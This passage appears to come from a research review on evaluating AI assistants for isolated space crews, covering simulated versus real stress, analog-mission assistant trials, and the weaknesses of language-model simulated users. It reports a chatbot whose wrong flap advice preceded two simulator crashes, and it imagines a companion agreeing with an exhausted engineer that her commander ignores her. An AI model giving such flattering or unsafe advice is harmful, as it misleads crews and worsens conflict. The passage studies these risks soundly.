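Peek and colleagues followed 12 staff who treat newborn babies through 51 real emergencies and 10 simulated ones. A measure of heart rate variability fell by a similar amount in both, but the staff felt less able to cope with the simulated emergencies. On a scale from −5 to 5, where negative scores mean demands exceed a person's ability to cope, they averaged 0.9 before real emergencies and −0.1 before simulated ones. Afterwards, the averages were 3.3 and 1.0. Anxiety was also higher in simulation, but not significantly. For these ratings, the analysis treated the 61 events as independent although they came from only 12 people, so its p-values are approximate.

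Ji and colleagues compared 191 real intubations (the insertion of a breathing tube) with 18 simulated ones, all performed by the same 18 trainee doctors. At the moment of intubation, heart rate had risen by a median of 16% with real patients and 26% in simulation. The researchers concluded that the responses were comparable because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), but a study this small could easily have missed a real difference, so the result doesn't justify that conclusion. When they compared each doctor's own responses, excluding one extreme case, 12 of 17 doctors reacted more strongly in simulation. The real and simulated cases may also have differed in urgency, because the simulated patient was deteriorating and the researchers had expected most of the real intubations to be planned.

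The clearest case of a simulation provoking more stress than reality comes from São Paulo. In *Is the advanced trauma life support simulation exam more stressful*, Quilici, Pogetti and colleagues measured the heart rate and blood pressure of 18 surgical residents during a practical exam on a mannequin and while they treated injured patients. Heart rate and systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two blood-pressure readings) were higher in the exam, at both the beginning and the end. The researchers had excluded patients with minor injuries from the real cases. But they had also excluded patients who needed heart compressions or emergency chest surgery, to avoid measuring physical effort.

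Other hospital studies conflict, and their samples are small enough that researchers can draw opposite conclusions from rather similar data. *Comparing the stress response using heart rate variability* (2023) reports no significant difference between real and simulated emergencies in 19 residents. *Simulation fails to replicate stress in trainees performing a technical procedure* concludes the opposite from eight anaesthetic trainees, although their average stress over the whole procedure did not differ significantly either. In *Stress levels during emergency care*, a doctoral thesis, blood pressure rose significantly only in the real emergencies, but the size of the rise did not differ significantly between real and simulated ones.

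Parachuting would make a good test because the danger is obvious and researchers can schedule the jump. *Experience, cortisol reactivity, and the coordination of emotional responses to skydiving* (44 participants) and *Short intense psychological stress induced by skydiving* (19 participants) measured real jumps but had no simulated ones for comparison.

### Why the reactions differ

People in a simulation know that a mistake will not kill anyone. *Detecting and Predicting Pilot Mental Workload Using Heart Rate Variability*, a review based mostly on simulator studies, suggests that this may make a simulated flight less mentally demanding than a real one, even when researchers introduce an emergency.

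People in a simulation also know that somebody is watching, which can increase stress. The São Paulo residents were taking an exam. The staff whom Peek and colleagues studied had an instructor with them in the simulations, but worked largely unobserved in real emergencies, apart from the heart monitor. The researchers had told them that nobody would assess their performance. This may not have reassured them, since earlier research had found that student paramedics regarded every simulation as a kind of assessment.

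Social pressure alone can provoke a strong reaction, even when it is staged. In the study by Di Nota and colleagues, officers' peak heart rate was about 8 beats a minute above rest in the computer exercise about a mass shooting, and about 15 above when the head of the police college questioned them in small groups. The two staged arguments raised it by more than 30, although the officers were in no danger and knew the scenes were exercises. However, the study did not record any real arguments for comparison.

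People who enter a simulation usually expect something to go wrong, so they may watch the instruments more closely than a crew would on a routine day seven months into a mission. In the simulations run by Ji and colleagues, doctors' heart rates stayed up for longer before the intubation, perhaps because they had learned from past simulations to expect trouble. Announcing a simulation beforehand may matter less than expected. Peek and colleagues cite a hospital study in which staff found announced and unannounced simulations equally stressful.

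The lack of lasting consequences in a simulation shows most clearly after it ends. Peek and colleagues found that twenty minutes after the event, the staff's heart measurements had returned closer to resting levels in the simulations than in the real emergencies. By then the staff had discussed the simulation with their instructor, which could have calmed them. But the effects of real danger can last much longer. In the skydiving study with 19 participants, cortisol was still higher two hours after landing than at the same time on a day without a jump. A fire on a spacecraft would also leave the crew with damaged equipment and the worry that it could happen again.

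Since some of these influences raise stress and others lower it, a simulation may match the average stress of a real emergency by coincidence. Fear of the examiner could raise a surgeon's heart rate as much as fear for the patient would. An AI monitor trained on such data would learn the signs of exam nerves, but a surgeon who fears for a patient might speak differently and make different mistakes.

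### Why an alarm needs the right level

A simulation agrees with reality in rank order if the people who react most strongly in one also react most strongly in the other. It agrees in level if the measured values match. The correlation among SWAT officers is evidence of agreement in rank order but not in level, because it would be just as high if every officer's heart beat 20 times a minute faster on real calls.

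Rank order is enough to decide which crew members need more practice, but an alarm with a fixed threshold also depends on the actual level of the reading. If a developer set a heart-rate alarm at 90 beats a minute because few pilots reached that in the simulator, the average pilot studied by Fuentes-García and colleagues would have exceeded it on the real mission. The alarm would sound so often that pilots would probably learn to ignore it.

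If the simulation is more stressful than reality, the alarm may fail to sound when it should. Ji and colleagues published figures for each doctor, and an alarm set at a 25% rise in heart rate would have sounded for 10 of the 18 in the simulation. Only two had a typical rise that large with real patients. If most of the real procedures were routine, the alarm would have been right not to sound in some cases, but the developer could not tell how many from the simulation alone.

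It is also unclear from these data whether the doctors who reacted most in the simulation were the ones who reacted most with real patients. The rank correlation between their reactions in the two settings is about 0.33, which could easily be chance in a group of 18. One doctor's heart rate typically rose by 14% with real patients and 53% in the simulation, while another's rose by 24% with real patients and 12% in the simulation. Several of the real-patient figures come from only one or two intubations, so noise might be hiding a stronger link.

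If everyone reacted more strongly to a real emergency than to a staged one by the same amount, the developer could correct the threshold after recording a few real events. If some people react more strongly and others less, each person needs a separate correction, and a small crew may never have enough emergencies to provide the data.

### Practising under stress

Crews also differ from most volunteers because they have trained for emergencies. In stress exposure training, people learn how stress affects them, practise ways of coping, and then use them under increasing pressure. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does Stress Training Generalize to Novel Settings?*, reported that the benefits carried over to a new stressor or a new task. This is encouraging for spaceflight, where crews cannot rehearse every possible emergency, but it does not show that the benefits extend to real danger.

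In 2018, Finseth and colleagues tested a similar idea using the virtual ISS fires that Sharp and colleagues reviewed. Twenty young men practised with either light smoke or none, then had to find and put out a fire in heavy smoke. Those who had practised with light smoke showed less bodily stress during the final fire but took considerably longer to put it out. They may have worked more carefully or felt less urgency. Either way, a developer who judged an assistant only by how calm the crew stayed would have missed the delay.

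In 2021 the same group compared three kinds of training in 57 people. One taught only the skills, one increased the stress in fixed steps, and one adapted the stress to each person. Stress fell in all three groups, and it fell most with the adaptive training, but the training did not significantly change how close people came to the fire. Both experiments tested people on the kind of fire they had practised with, so they offer no evidence that the training would help in other emergencies, such as medical ones.

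The effect of training is another reason to choose test participants carefully. A stress alarm tuned on untrained students may miss the smaller reactions of an experienced crew.

### How much fear and hostility researchers may induce

Participants in these studies must consent, and they can stop. In *Physiological stress differentially impacts cognitive performance*, 57 Canadian police officers took part in scenarios about people in a mental health crisis, after researchers told them they could withdraw at any point without penalty. These protections also make the scenario less frightening, because participants know it is staged and that they can end it.

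A staged emergency would be more convincing if the crew did not know it was staged, but the American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids psychologists to deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. A researcher therefore could not make a crew believe for an hour that their air was running out.

Di Nota and colleagues also limited their scenarios for practical reasons. They left out potentially traumatic material because it can interfere with learning and make later mistakes more likely. They also ended the promotion scene soon after the actor's outburst, once the officer had had a chance to calm things down.

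The same restraint limits what an AI can learn from the recordings. They can include an actor shouting across a table for a minute, but not someone who believes a crewmate has put everyone's life at risk and still has to share a cabin with that person. Adding more volunteers would not fill this gap, because the researchers would have to stop each scenario at the same point.

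## What have trials of AI assistants in simulated missions shown?

Researchers have tested AI assistants with crews in mock Mars stations and with astronauts on the International Space Station. Most participants could use the assistants, and some liked them. In laboratory tests, people solved simulated spacecraft faults faster with an assistant's help. However, none of the published results comes from a crew in a serious quarrel or a real emergency, and experts rarely checked whether the advice was safe. The clearest evidence of harm comes from research outside isolated, confined and extreme environments, in which two pilots crashed in a flight simulator after a language model gave them wrong advice.

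These trials measure different things, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a base's water recycler fails and the assistant suggests another way to purify water. An engineer may like the assistant because it has a pleasant voice. She may find it usable, meaning she can get an answer without much trouble. It performs well if the crew has clean water sooner with it than without it. Its advice is safe if nobody who follows it gets ill, even when the engineer is tired and leaves something out of her question. An assistant could do well on the first three measures and still recommend something dangerous once in 200 answers, which a trial with a handful of people would probably miss.

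### Liking and usability

Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, tested a voice assistant called Harmony with seven volunteers aged 21 to 31. Volunteers clicked a mouse, asked a question aloud, and heard an answer generated by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model now several generations old. They used Harmony in an ordinary room a week before their mission, then on days 4, 8 and 12 of a two-week stay at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah. On day 12 they used it outdoors in mock spacesuits.

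The researchers invented 15 situations and had the volunteers ask Harmony a suitable question in each. Some were serious, such as a crewmate with a dislocated shoulder or a fault in the water supply. Others involved making pancakes from dried ingredients or playing a quiz. After each session, the volunteers rated 13 aspects of the experience on a scale from −3 to 3.

All the average ratings were positive. Over the sessions, the volunteers found Harmony more attractive and stimulating, but less dependable and useful. They also became less sure that they could trust its answers. A developer who asked only whether they liked the assistant would have missed these declines.

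The desert's contribution to this is hard to judge. Everyone went through the sessions in the same order, so fatigue increased while the novelty wore off. The questions also changed between sessions, and the paper gives two different accounts of where the sessions on days 4 and 8 took place.

The volunteers also rated the quality of each answer, from 0 for a failure to 5 for a complete and correct answer. The average was 3.7. Answers about pancakes scored 4.7, a relaxation exercise for stress 3.1, and water purification 1.9, the lowest score. Only two of the seven volunteers were satisfied with Harmony's first answer about water. Yet the group's average confidence in the water answers was 69%, the second-highest figure for any of the 15 questions. This seems inconsistent with the report by Hilgers and colleagues that participants repeatedly expressed doubts about these answers. The confidence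 scores all lay between 58% and 71%, so their order may be mostly chance, but they give developers no reason to treat a crew's confidence as a sign that the advice is right.

The researchers do not report having a doctor or engineer check Harmony's answers. In the paper's example, Harmony's advice for the dislocated shoulder was to keep the arm still and apply a cold pack. The volunteers rated its answers to this question 4.1 on average, but people who don't know how to treat a dislocated shoulder cannot easily judge whether that advice is enough. Nobody was hurt, and although the researchers expected the last session to be stressful, they did not measure stress. The study therefore provides evidence about whether the volunteers liked Harmony and found it usable, but very little about safety.

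### Performance on technical tasks

A better test of performance is to give people similar problems with and without the assistant. Josan, Dutta and Abbott (2024) did this with Daphne-AT, a virtual assistant that helps crews diagnose spacecraft faults. Each of the 12 participants dealt with five faults with the assistant and five without it, and the researchers measured how many faults they resolved and how long they took. Josan (2022) reported in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne AT* that performance improved with the assistant in tests using a virtual model of HERA, the NASA habitat in Houston. The laboratory participants were graduate students, according to Starlust's *AI assistant may help astronauts solve emergencies in space*. They resolved faults faster with Daphne-AT and reported less mental workload, but their situational awareness stayed about the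 same.

These gains may not carry over to professional crews. Researchers later tested Daphne-AT in HERA itself, with eight crews of four that included experienced engineers and pilots, and Starlust reports different results. The HERA crews knew more than the students and were also living in confinement, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

The "Staying Alive!" experiment more closely reflected a choice that a Mars crew would often face, between an immediate answer from a machine and a later one from a person. It took place during AMADEE-24, a mock Mars mission run by the Austrian Space Forum in 2024. *Staying Alive* (Bhatia, Schirm and colleagues, 2024) describes how crew members looked after a simulated photobioreactor, a device that uses living organisms such as algae to produce oxygen. They worked under four conditions: no support, an AI chatbot, a support centre whose messages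 took 10 minutes to arrive, and both the chatbot and the support centre. The fourth condition could show whether people check the chatbot's advice with the support centre or stop consulting the centre at all. Because the reactor was simulated, the researchers could also let a crew follow bad advice without endangering anyone. But the published abstract doesn't give results or the number of participants, so for now the experiment is useful mainly as a model for other trials.

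In a July 2025 trial, an astronaut on the space station controlled four robots in a mock Martian landscape in Germany as part of the Surface Avatar project. He could type questions to NealAI, a chat assistant that looks up mission documents and the state of the robots before it answers. Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues report in *NealAI* that he asked it five set questions in his own words and then spent a few minutes asking whatever he liked.

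NealAI made mistakes on simple matters. It wrongly said that the fastest of the four robots was a small four-legged one, and it gave a false answer about how to realign the overlays on the control screen. It did better when it lacked information, such as which robot had the most cameras, because it said so. The astronaut rated its help between 3 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 6. He gave it 4 for information about the control screen, although one of its false answers was about that screen.

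The developers also tested NealAI on the ground with software copies of the robots. One developer judged 76% of 387 answers to be correct. When NealAI consulted the wrong source for a question about the control screen, only 5% of its answers were right. These percentages measure performance, but a developer would need to know more before calling the assistant safe, because an answer that names the wrong robot as the fastest counts the same as one that leads an astronaut to drive a robot into the lander.

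Knestel and colleagues say that the session in orbit confirmed many of their findings from the ground. Of these trials, theirs comes closest to comparing a simulation with real operations. However, the two tests were not independent, because the developers had added the astronaut's questions to the set they used on the ground. The orbital session also involved only one person, who was in no danger and was keen to try the system.

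### Stress and loneliness

The best-known assistant on the space station is CIMON, a floating, ball-shaped robot with a face on its screen. Airbus built it for the German Aerospace Center (DLR). According to DLR's *CIMON back on Earth after 14 months on the ISS* (2019), it worked with the astronaut Alexander Gerst for 90 minutes in November 2018 and showed that its basic functions worked. Luca Parmitano later tried an improved version, and DLR's *CIMON-2 makes its debut on the ISS* (2020) lists the effects of stress and isolation among the project's research topics. Airbus' *CIMON-2 makes its successful debut on the ISS* (2020) expresses hope that such systems "could reduce stress" caused by isolation or group dynamics.

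DLR's *CIMON* describes the sessions with astronauts Gerst, Parmitano and Matthias Maurer as technology demonstrations. *Off-World Mental Health*, a paper on technology for well-being in space, says that CIMON has helped astronauts with work tasks and that responding to their emotions is a future aim. CIMON was active on the station again in July 2025, and NASA's *CIMON, an AI-powered robotic technology assistant, is pictured after being activated* (2025) described it as a test of how AI affects crew support. None of these accounts compares astronauts' stress with and without CIMON or mentions a dispute involving it.

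An older interactive self-help program, covering conflict and depression, addressed conflict more directly. The review *Automated Psychotherapy in a Spaceflight Environment* reports that six people tried it during eight months in an analog mission. They found the parts about conflict and stress particularly helpful and wanted to learn how to use them to help their crewmates. These opinions are encouraging, but they do not show that the participants quarrelled less.

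The most ambitious trial of emotional support is a planned test of COSMIC, a companion based on a language model. It has an animated face that changes with the tone of the conversation, and it can refer back to what a crew member said earlier in the mission. In *COSMIC*, Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Covaci and colleagues (2026) plan to have up to 30 volunteers at the LunAres station in Poland talk to the companion for at least 20 minutes a day during 14-day missions.

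Their preprint also includes unpublished pilot results. Average stress scores fell from 18.4 before the mission to 17.0 afterwards, and average loneliness scores fell from 40.4 to 36.6. The researchers do not say how many people took part. There may have been only five, since all 16 item averages on their questionnaire about the companion are multiples of 0.2 and the spread of the scores also fits a group of that size.

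COSMIC may have had nothing to do with the improvement. People are often nervous before a mission and calmer once it is under way, as in the 14-day chamber study by Shved and colleagues. To separate COSMIC's effect from this pattern, researchers would need similar crews living in the same station without the companion. Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues plan to use older data from the University of Central Florida for comparison, so any difference could also come from the place, the people or the schedule.

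The pilot participants were lukewarm about COSMIC. They rated its attractiveness at 0.1 and its stimulation at −0.2, while Harmony's attractiveness reached 2.2 on the same kind of scale. They gave COSMIC 4.4 for friendliness but only 2.2 for trustworthiness, although their answers to a separate trust questionnaire were more favourable. Their ratings of how well the crew got on stayed positive overall, so the pilot did not test what COSMIC would do in a crew in conflict.

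Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues describe an ongoing 12-month study with 60 analog astronauts in an abstract for a 2026 space congress. So far, participants' conversations with COSMIC have grown longer over time, and participants have reported feeling less isolated. Longer conversations could be a good sign, or they could mean that people were talking to COSMIC instead of each other. Neither the preprint nor the abstract mentions checking the conversations for harmful replies. For example, a companion might agree with an exhausted engineer that her commander is deliberately ignoring her. She might feel better that evening and rate the conversation highly, while relations among the crew got worse.

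*Advanced System Engineering Approaches to Emerging Challenges in Planetary and Deep-Space Exploration* (de Curtò, LiCalzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger benefit, stating that early studies indicate a 23% reduction in reported stress during simulated long missions with language-model support. The claim takes up one sentence in a paper that is mostly about electronics for spacecraft and rovers. The sentence has no reference, and the paper doesn't describe the participants, the length of the missions or how stress was measured. Its section on language models cites three papers on the subject, all with de Curtò as first author. Judging by their titles, they concern reasoning and decisions in software agents, and none is a trial with a crew.

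Other work also makes it doubtful that these early studies exist. Sharp and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2024 and found no qualifying study of AI for improving mood. In 2026, Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues called COSMIC the first documented deployment of its kind in an analog mission. Stress fell by about 8% among its pilot participants. No known primary study supports the 23% figure, so it cannot be relied on.

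### Safety of the advice

Medical assistants have had the most relevant expert scrutiny, because doctors can compare their advice with what they would do themselves. The Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, a prototype from Google and NASA, handled three simulated cases in its first round of tests. According to TechSpot's *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy*, three physicians, one of them an astronaut, assessed how it took a medical history, reasoned about the case and recommended treatment. It scored 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain.

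These scores come closer to testing safety than a crew's satisfaction would, but they don't show how serious the mistakes were. The 26% that the assistant missed for flank pain could be a few questions it should have asked, or treatment that would have harmed the patient. The scores also cover only the assistant's own handling of a case, and a frightened crew member might describe the pain badly or misunderstand the instructions.

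Some developers also want to use analog missions to train AI assistants. Pack, Harney and colleagues (2024), in *SPACEGUARDIAN-GPT*, describe a medical and psychological assistant trained on data from simulated missions that one organisation has run since 2016. If its developers tested it in more missions of the same kind, a good result would be weak evidence of how it would treat a crew in real danger.

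A cockpit simulator trial best shows how an assistant that looks helpful can do harm. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues gave each of 23 pilots one of two assistants. The first was a chatbot based on Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, with access to aircraft manuals and other aviation documents. Pilots could ask it questions by voice or text. The second, LISA, compared the state of the aircraft with past accidents and gave short warnings without being asked.

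The pilots flew two scenarios modelled on real accidents, both set at a mountain airport in Colorado. In the first, the engine was producing less power than it should, and the only safe course was to abandon the take-off. None of the pilots with the chatbot did so, compared with 80% of those with LISA. In the second, the engine worked, but the pilots had to choose the right runway, set the wing flaps correctly and climb over high ground in hot, thin air. They had two attempts. All the pilots with LISA succeeded, compared with 36% of those with the chatbot.

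Nine of the 11 pilots in the chatbot group did not consult it in the second scenario. Arnold and colleagues think the first scenario had left them frustrated and distrustful. The other two asked it about the flaps. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly lowered, but this aircraft needed them fully up in those conditions. The chatbot gave the answer that suits a training aircraft, and both pilots crashed. Its answer confirmed a mistake that many pilots were already inclined to make, and gave a pilot with doubts no further reason to look in the manual.

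The chatbot was probably not the only cause of these crashes, because five of the nine pilots who ignored it also crashed. The study had no group without any AI, so it cannot show whether pilots did worse with the chatbot than they would have alone. LISA also differed from the chatbot in two ways, since it spoke up without being asked and received live readings from the aircraft. The chatbot's answers depended on documents and on what the pilot thought to ask, and a pilot who has not noticed that the engine is weak will not ask about it.

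Some of the numbers are also unclear. If 11 pilots had the chatbot, 12 should have had LISA, but 80% of 12 is not a whole number. The researchers excluded pilots who declined to fly because of the conditions, which may explain the mismatch. Declining was a safe decision, so readers would need to know how many pilots in each group declined.

This workshop paper studied people who flew alone on a consumer flight simulator and went home afterwards, so it provides no evidence about isolation or conflict between crew members. Its chatbot is also several generations old, and newer models may make the same mistake less often. Unlike most trials with mock crews, however, the study put people in simulated situations where bad advice could be fatal and counted the crashes.

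The pilots also rated their assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5. LISA scored much higher on average, which in this case correctly reflected which assistant was more helpful. Individual ratings were less reliable. Some pilots gave the chatbot a 3 or a 4 because they had hardly used it or did not want to offend the researchers. One inexperienced pilot deliberately ignored LISA's warnings, crashed, and gave it a 1 for failing to prevent the accident.

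## Can a language model stand in for a distressed person talking to an assistant?

Language models that play customers or patients tend to be politer, more forthcoming and less varied than people playing the same roles. This usually makes an assistant look more capable than it is, although in one study people sometimes succeeded on tasks where simulated users always failed. In counselling research, simulated patients also get over their distress too quickly. None of these studies took place in an isolated, confined and extreme environment, and most of their human participants were also role-playing.

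### How a simulated user works

To create a simulated user, a developer writes a prompt that gives a language model a persona and a goal. For the quarrel over water, the persona might be an engineer who has slept badly and believes the doctor is taking more than her share. His goal might be to get the assistant to report her to the commander. The prompt also lists what he knows and tells the model to write one message at a time and send a stop signal when he is satisfied or gives up.

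A program passes the model's first message to the assistant, passes the reply back, and repeats this until the stop signal or a fixed limit. Between messages, the assistant can use its tools, for example to look up water meter readings. The developer runs each scenario several times because both models can answer differently each time.

If a task has a right answer, a program can easily check whether the assistant booked the right flight or ordered the right part. No such check exists for a quarrel, so the developer might have another model grade the conversation, or have the simulated engineer rate it. A simulated user may therefore need to judge an assistant as a person would, as well as talk like one.

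### Customers played by people and by models

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities with τ-bench, in which an assistant serves customers of an airline and an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. In this study, 451 adults in the United States, in three separate groups, and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 tasks, always with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the assistant.

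The User-Sim Index (USI) summarises how closely a simulator matches people, on a scale from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)) / 6

D1 to D4 compare how simulated and human users talk. Each is an average of scores for several habits, such as saying "please" or "thanks". To score a habit, the researchers measured its frequency in each group, doubled the smaller frequency, divided it by the sum of the two and multiplied by 100, so equal frequencies would score 100. Polite words appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48.

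Eval compares ratings of the same conversations by people and by models. It is 100 minus the average difference between the two sets of ratings, as a percentage of the rating scale. ECE, the expected calibration error, measures whether the assistant succeeds as often with simulated users as with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between the two success rates across levels, giving more weight to levels with more tasks.

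| Part of the index | What it compares | Best simulator | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Style, such as length and politeness | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| D2 | How much information users give, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| D3 | Questions, doubt and pushback | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| D4 | Reactions to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Eval | Ratings of the assistant | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| 100 × (1 − ECE) | Success rates | 88.1 | 91.9 |
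| USI | Average of the six | 76.0 | 92.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator overall. The human scores measure how closely the three groups of participants matched one another, so 92.7 is a realistic ceiling for a simulator.

The simulators were weakest at imitating people's style. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. When the assistant asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, one participant typed only a name and postcode. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

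More capable models do not necessarily simulate customers more realistically. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Realism tended to rise with general ability only among OpenAI's models.

Zhou and colleagues also report that simulators rarely show real frustration or push back when the assistant makes a mistake. In one task, the assistant found the wrong booking. The human customer twice wrote "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologised and asked for help finding the right one. The statistics are less clear. In a comparison on 50 tasks, words expressing emotion appeared in 1.3% of messages from both people and GPT-5-mini, but these counts cover whole conversations, not just the messages after a mistake. The models also differed widely, with D4 scores from 43.3 to 88.1, so many simulators lack frustration, but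 not all to the same degree.

The assistant succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", because a customer who volunteers every detail and goes along with mistakes removes much of the difficulty. But a simulator can get the success rate nearly right and still behave unlike a person. A developer who checked only the success rate would have thought Gemini 2.5 Flash a good stand-in. Its calibration error was 0.086, close to the 0.081 between groups of people, but its D4 score was only 43.6.

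Simulated ratings were also too generous. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's resemblance to a human higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance by 18%. Of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check, people judged 70.6% successful. The researchers conclude that the check misses much of what users care about. But some customers may not have noticed that the assistant had changed the wrong order, so their satisfaction does not prove that the check was wrong.

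The human baseline was also staged, since the participants were paid volunteers who followed a written role and had no real flight to lose. A stranded passenger might be much angrier, or might be polite because they badly needed help. The researchers also used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which the participant played the role poorly or answered the survey carelessly. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected 15, including six that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject surly participants, those who remained would be more cooperative than the full group, and the true gap between people and language models would be larger.

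### Simulated users can also make tasks look too hard

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks. To measure difficulty, they had GPT-4o play both the customer and the assistant five times on each task. They chose three tasks at each of six levels, from zero to five successes. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of the tasks with the same assistant.

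With the American participants, the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 50% in the simulation. That looks like good agreement, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The researchers calculated it in a similar way to Zhou and colleagues:

ECE = Σ wᵢ × |human success at level i − simulated success at level i|

Here wᵢ is the share of human attempts at level i. Because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, overestimates and underestimates cannot cancel out as they do in the overall average. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation.

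The result for the hardest tasks is partly built into the method, because a simulated success rate of 0% can only match or underestimate the human rate. A task that GPT-4o would complete one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row, so some "impossible" tasks may have scored 0% by chance. The overestimate at the 60% level is harder to explain this way, since people could have done better or worse than that. But each level contains only three tasks, and a different three might have given another pattern.

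Simulators that are too easy on average can still fail on a task that many people would complete, so a developer can't correct simulated scores by subtracting the same number of points from each.

The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users, and judged who was at fault. The assistant alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. Human users were more often at fault than simulated ones (62.2% against 40.0%), for example because they misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. A developer who relied on simulated failures might work on how an assistant carries out clear requests, when the crew's main problem will be making themselves understood.

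Some groups were harder to simulate than others. The calibration error was 11.7 points for white Americans who mainly spoke Standard American English, 20.3 for Black Americans who mainly spoke African American Vernacular English, and 18.9 for Indians aged 18 to 34. These differences suggest that a simulator that works for one member of an international crew may not work for another. All the conversations were in English, so the study provides no evidence about crews that switch between English and Russian.

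### Patients asking a chatbot for advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), reports a randomised study in which 1,298 people in the UK were given short medical cases written by doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

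The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the cases directly, but people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. These people named a relevant condition less often than participants without a chatbot, and were no better at choosing what to do.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the participant left something important out of the first message, and the participant added further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Several participants mainly asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of all conversations or slightly more, but participants often left it out of their final answers.

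The researchers then replaced the participants with language models and ran 300 more conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, which made the chatbots look considerably more useful than they had been to people. The simulated patients' choices also varied much less than people's, and for 26 of the 30 combinations of case and chatbot, all ten chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

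The simulation was also a poor guide to which cases would go badly. If the simulation were perfect, a case that scored 10 points higher than another with simulated patients would also score 10 points higher with humans. The actual increase was 2 to 3 points for the choice of action, and the margin of error excluded zero only for GPT-4o. Simulated and human scores for naming conditions showed no relationship. Bean and colleagues had only ten cases and added this experiment after registering the plan for the main study, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a developer who used simulated patients to find the emergencies an assistant handles worst could easily have picked the wrong ones.

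The models in this study are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues also point out that because the participants did not actually have a headache, the study leaves out the urgency and stress of dangerous symptoms. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), a study of chatbots in invented health scenarios, adds that online volunteers have less reason than real patients to seek approval or protect a working relationship. Those motives could strongly affect what a person says on a small crew, where the doctor may also be a friend and the patient may fear being taken off a spacewalk.

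### Patients in distress

The studies most relevant to a crew assistant come from counselling, where researchers use simulated patients to train students and test chatbots. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated depressed patients with real people in conversations about depression. It covered 14 simulators, made by combining seven language models with two methods of constructing a patient.

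Throughout the first 16 messages of the human conversations, more than 40% of patients were still stuck on their original problem. Most simulated patients had moved on by about the third message and sounded more positive by the fourth. People wrote an average of 18 words per message, while the simulators' averages ranged from 64 to 319. At any moment, roughly 30% to 50% of people were emotionally neutral, but simulated patients almost always expressed a clear feeling.

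Twenty mental health professionals compared pairs of simulated conversations, and their majority choice matched the researchers' ranking for 92% of the pairs. They described the less realistic patients as too polished and self-aware, and the more realistic ones as hesitant and fragmented. Their agreement supports the ranking, but even the top simulator scored only 61.8 out of 100 for similarity to the human conversations.

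One explanation is that safety training makes it harder for language models to imitate depressed speech. Another is that the simulated patients' counsellor, also a language model, may have hurried them towards solutions in a way that the human patients' partners did not. Hoang and colleagues got the same pattern with a second counsellor, but that was a language model too.

The human conversations were either acted or came from online volunteers rather than from recorded therapy, because privacy and ethics restrict access to clinical records. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that simulated clients revealed their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than human role-players, and that counsellors responded by repeating facts back to them and doing less to help the conversation along. The study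 used a single older model, Mixtral 8x7B, but its result suggests that an easy client changes how the other speaker behaves, which is a concern when that speaker is an AI in training.

Results were more favourable in *DiaCBT* (2025), where three experts rated simulated clients as very accurate, but the experts were judging whether the clients matched the written profiles of their thoughts and feelings, not whether they behaved like real clients. A simulated engineer could mention every grievance in his profile and still accept advice far too readily. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), which covers testing chatbots with simulated patients, warns that language models without extra constraints often fail to portray resistance convincingly. According to *EmoPatient* (2026), developers of simulated patients have rarely made changing emotions a main aim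 or tested for them.

### What an assistant would learn from an easy user

When developers train an assistant by reinforcement learning, it talks with simulated users, and a reward after each conversation that goes well makes it more likely to repeat what it did.

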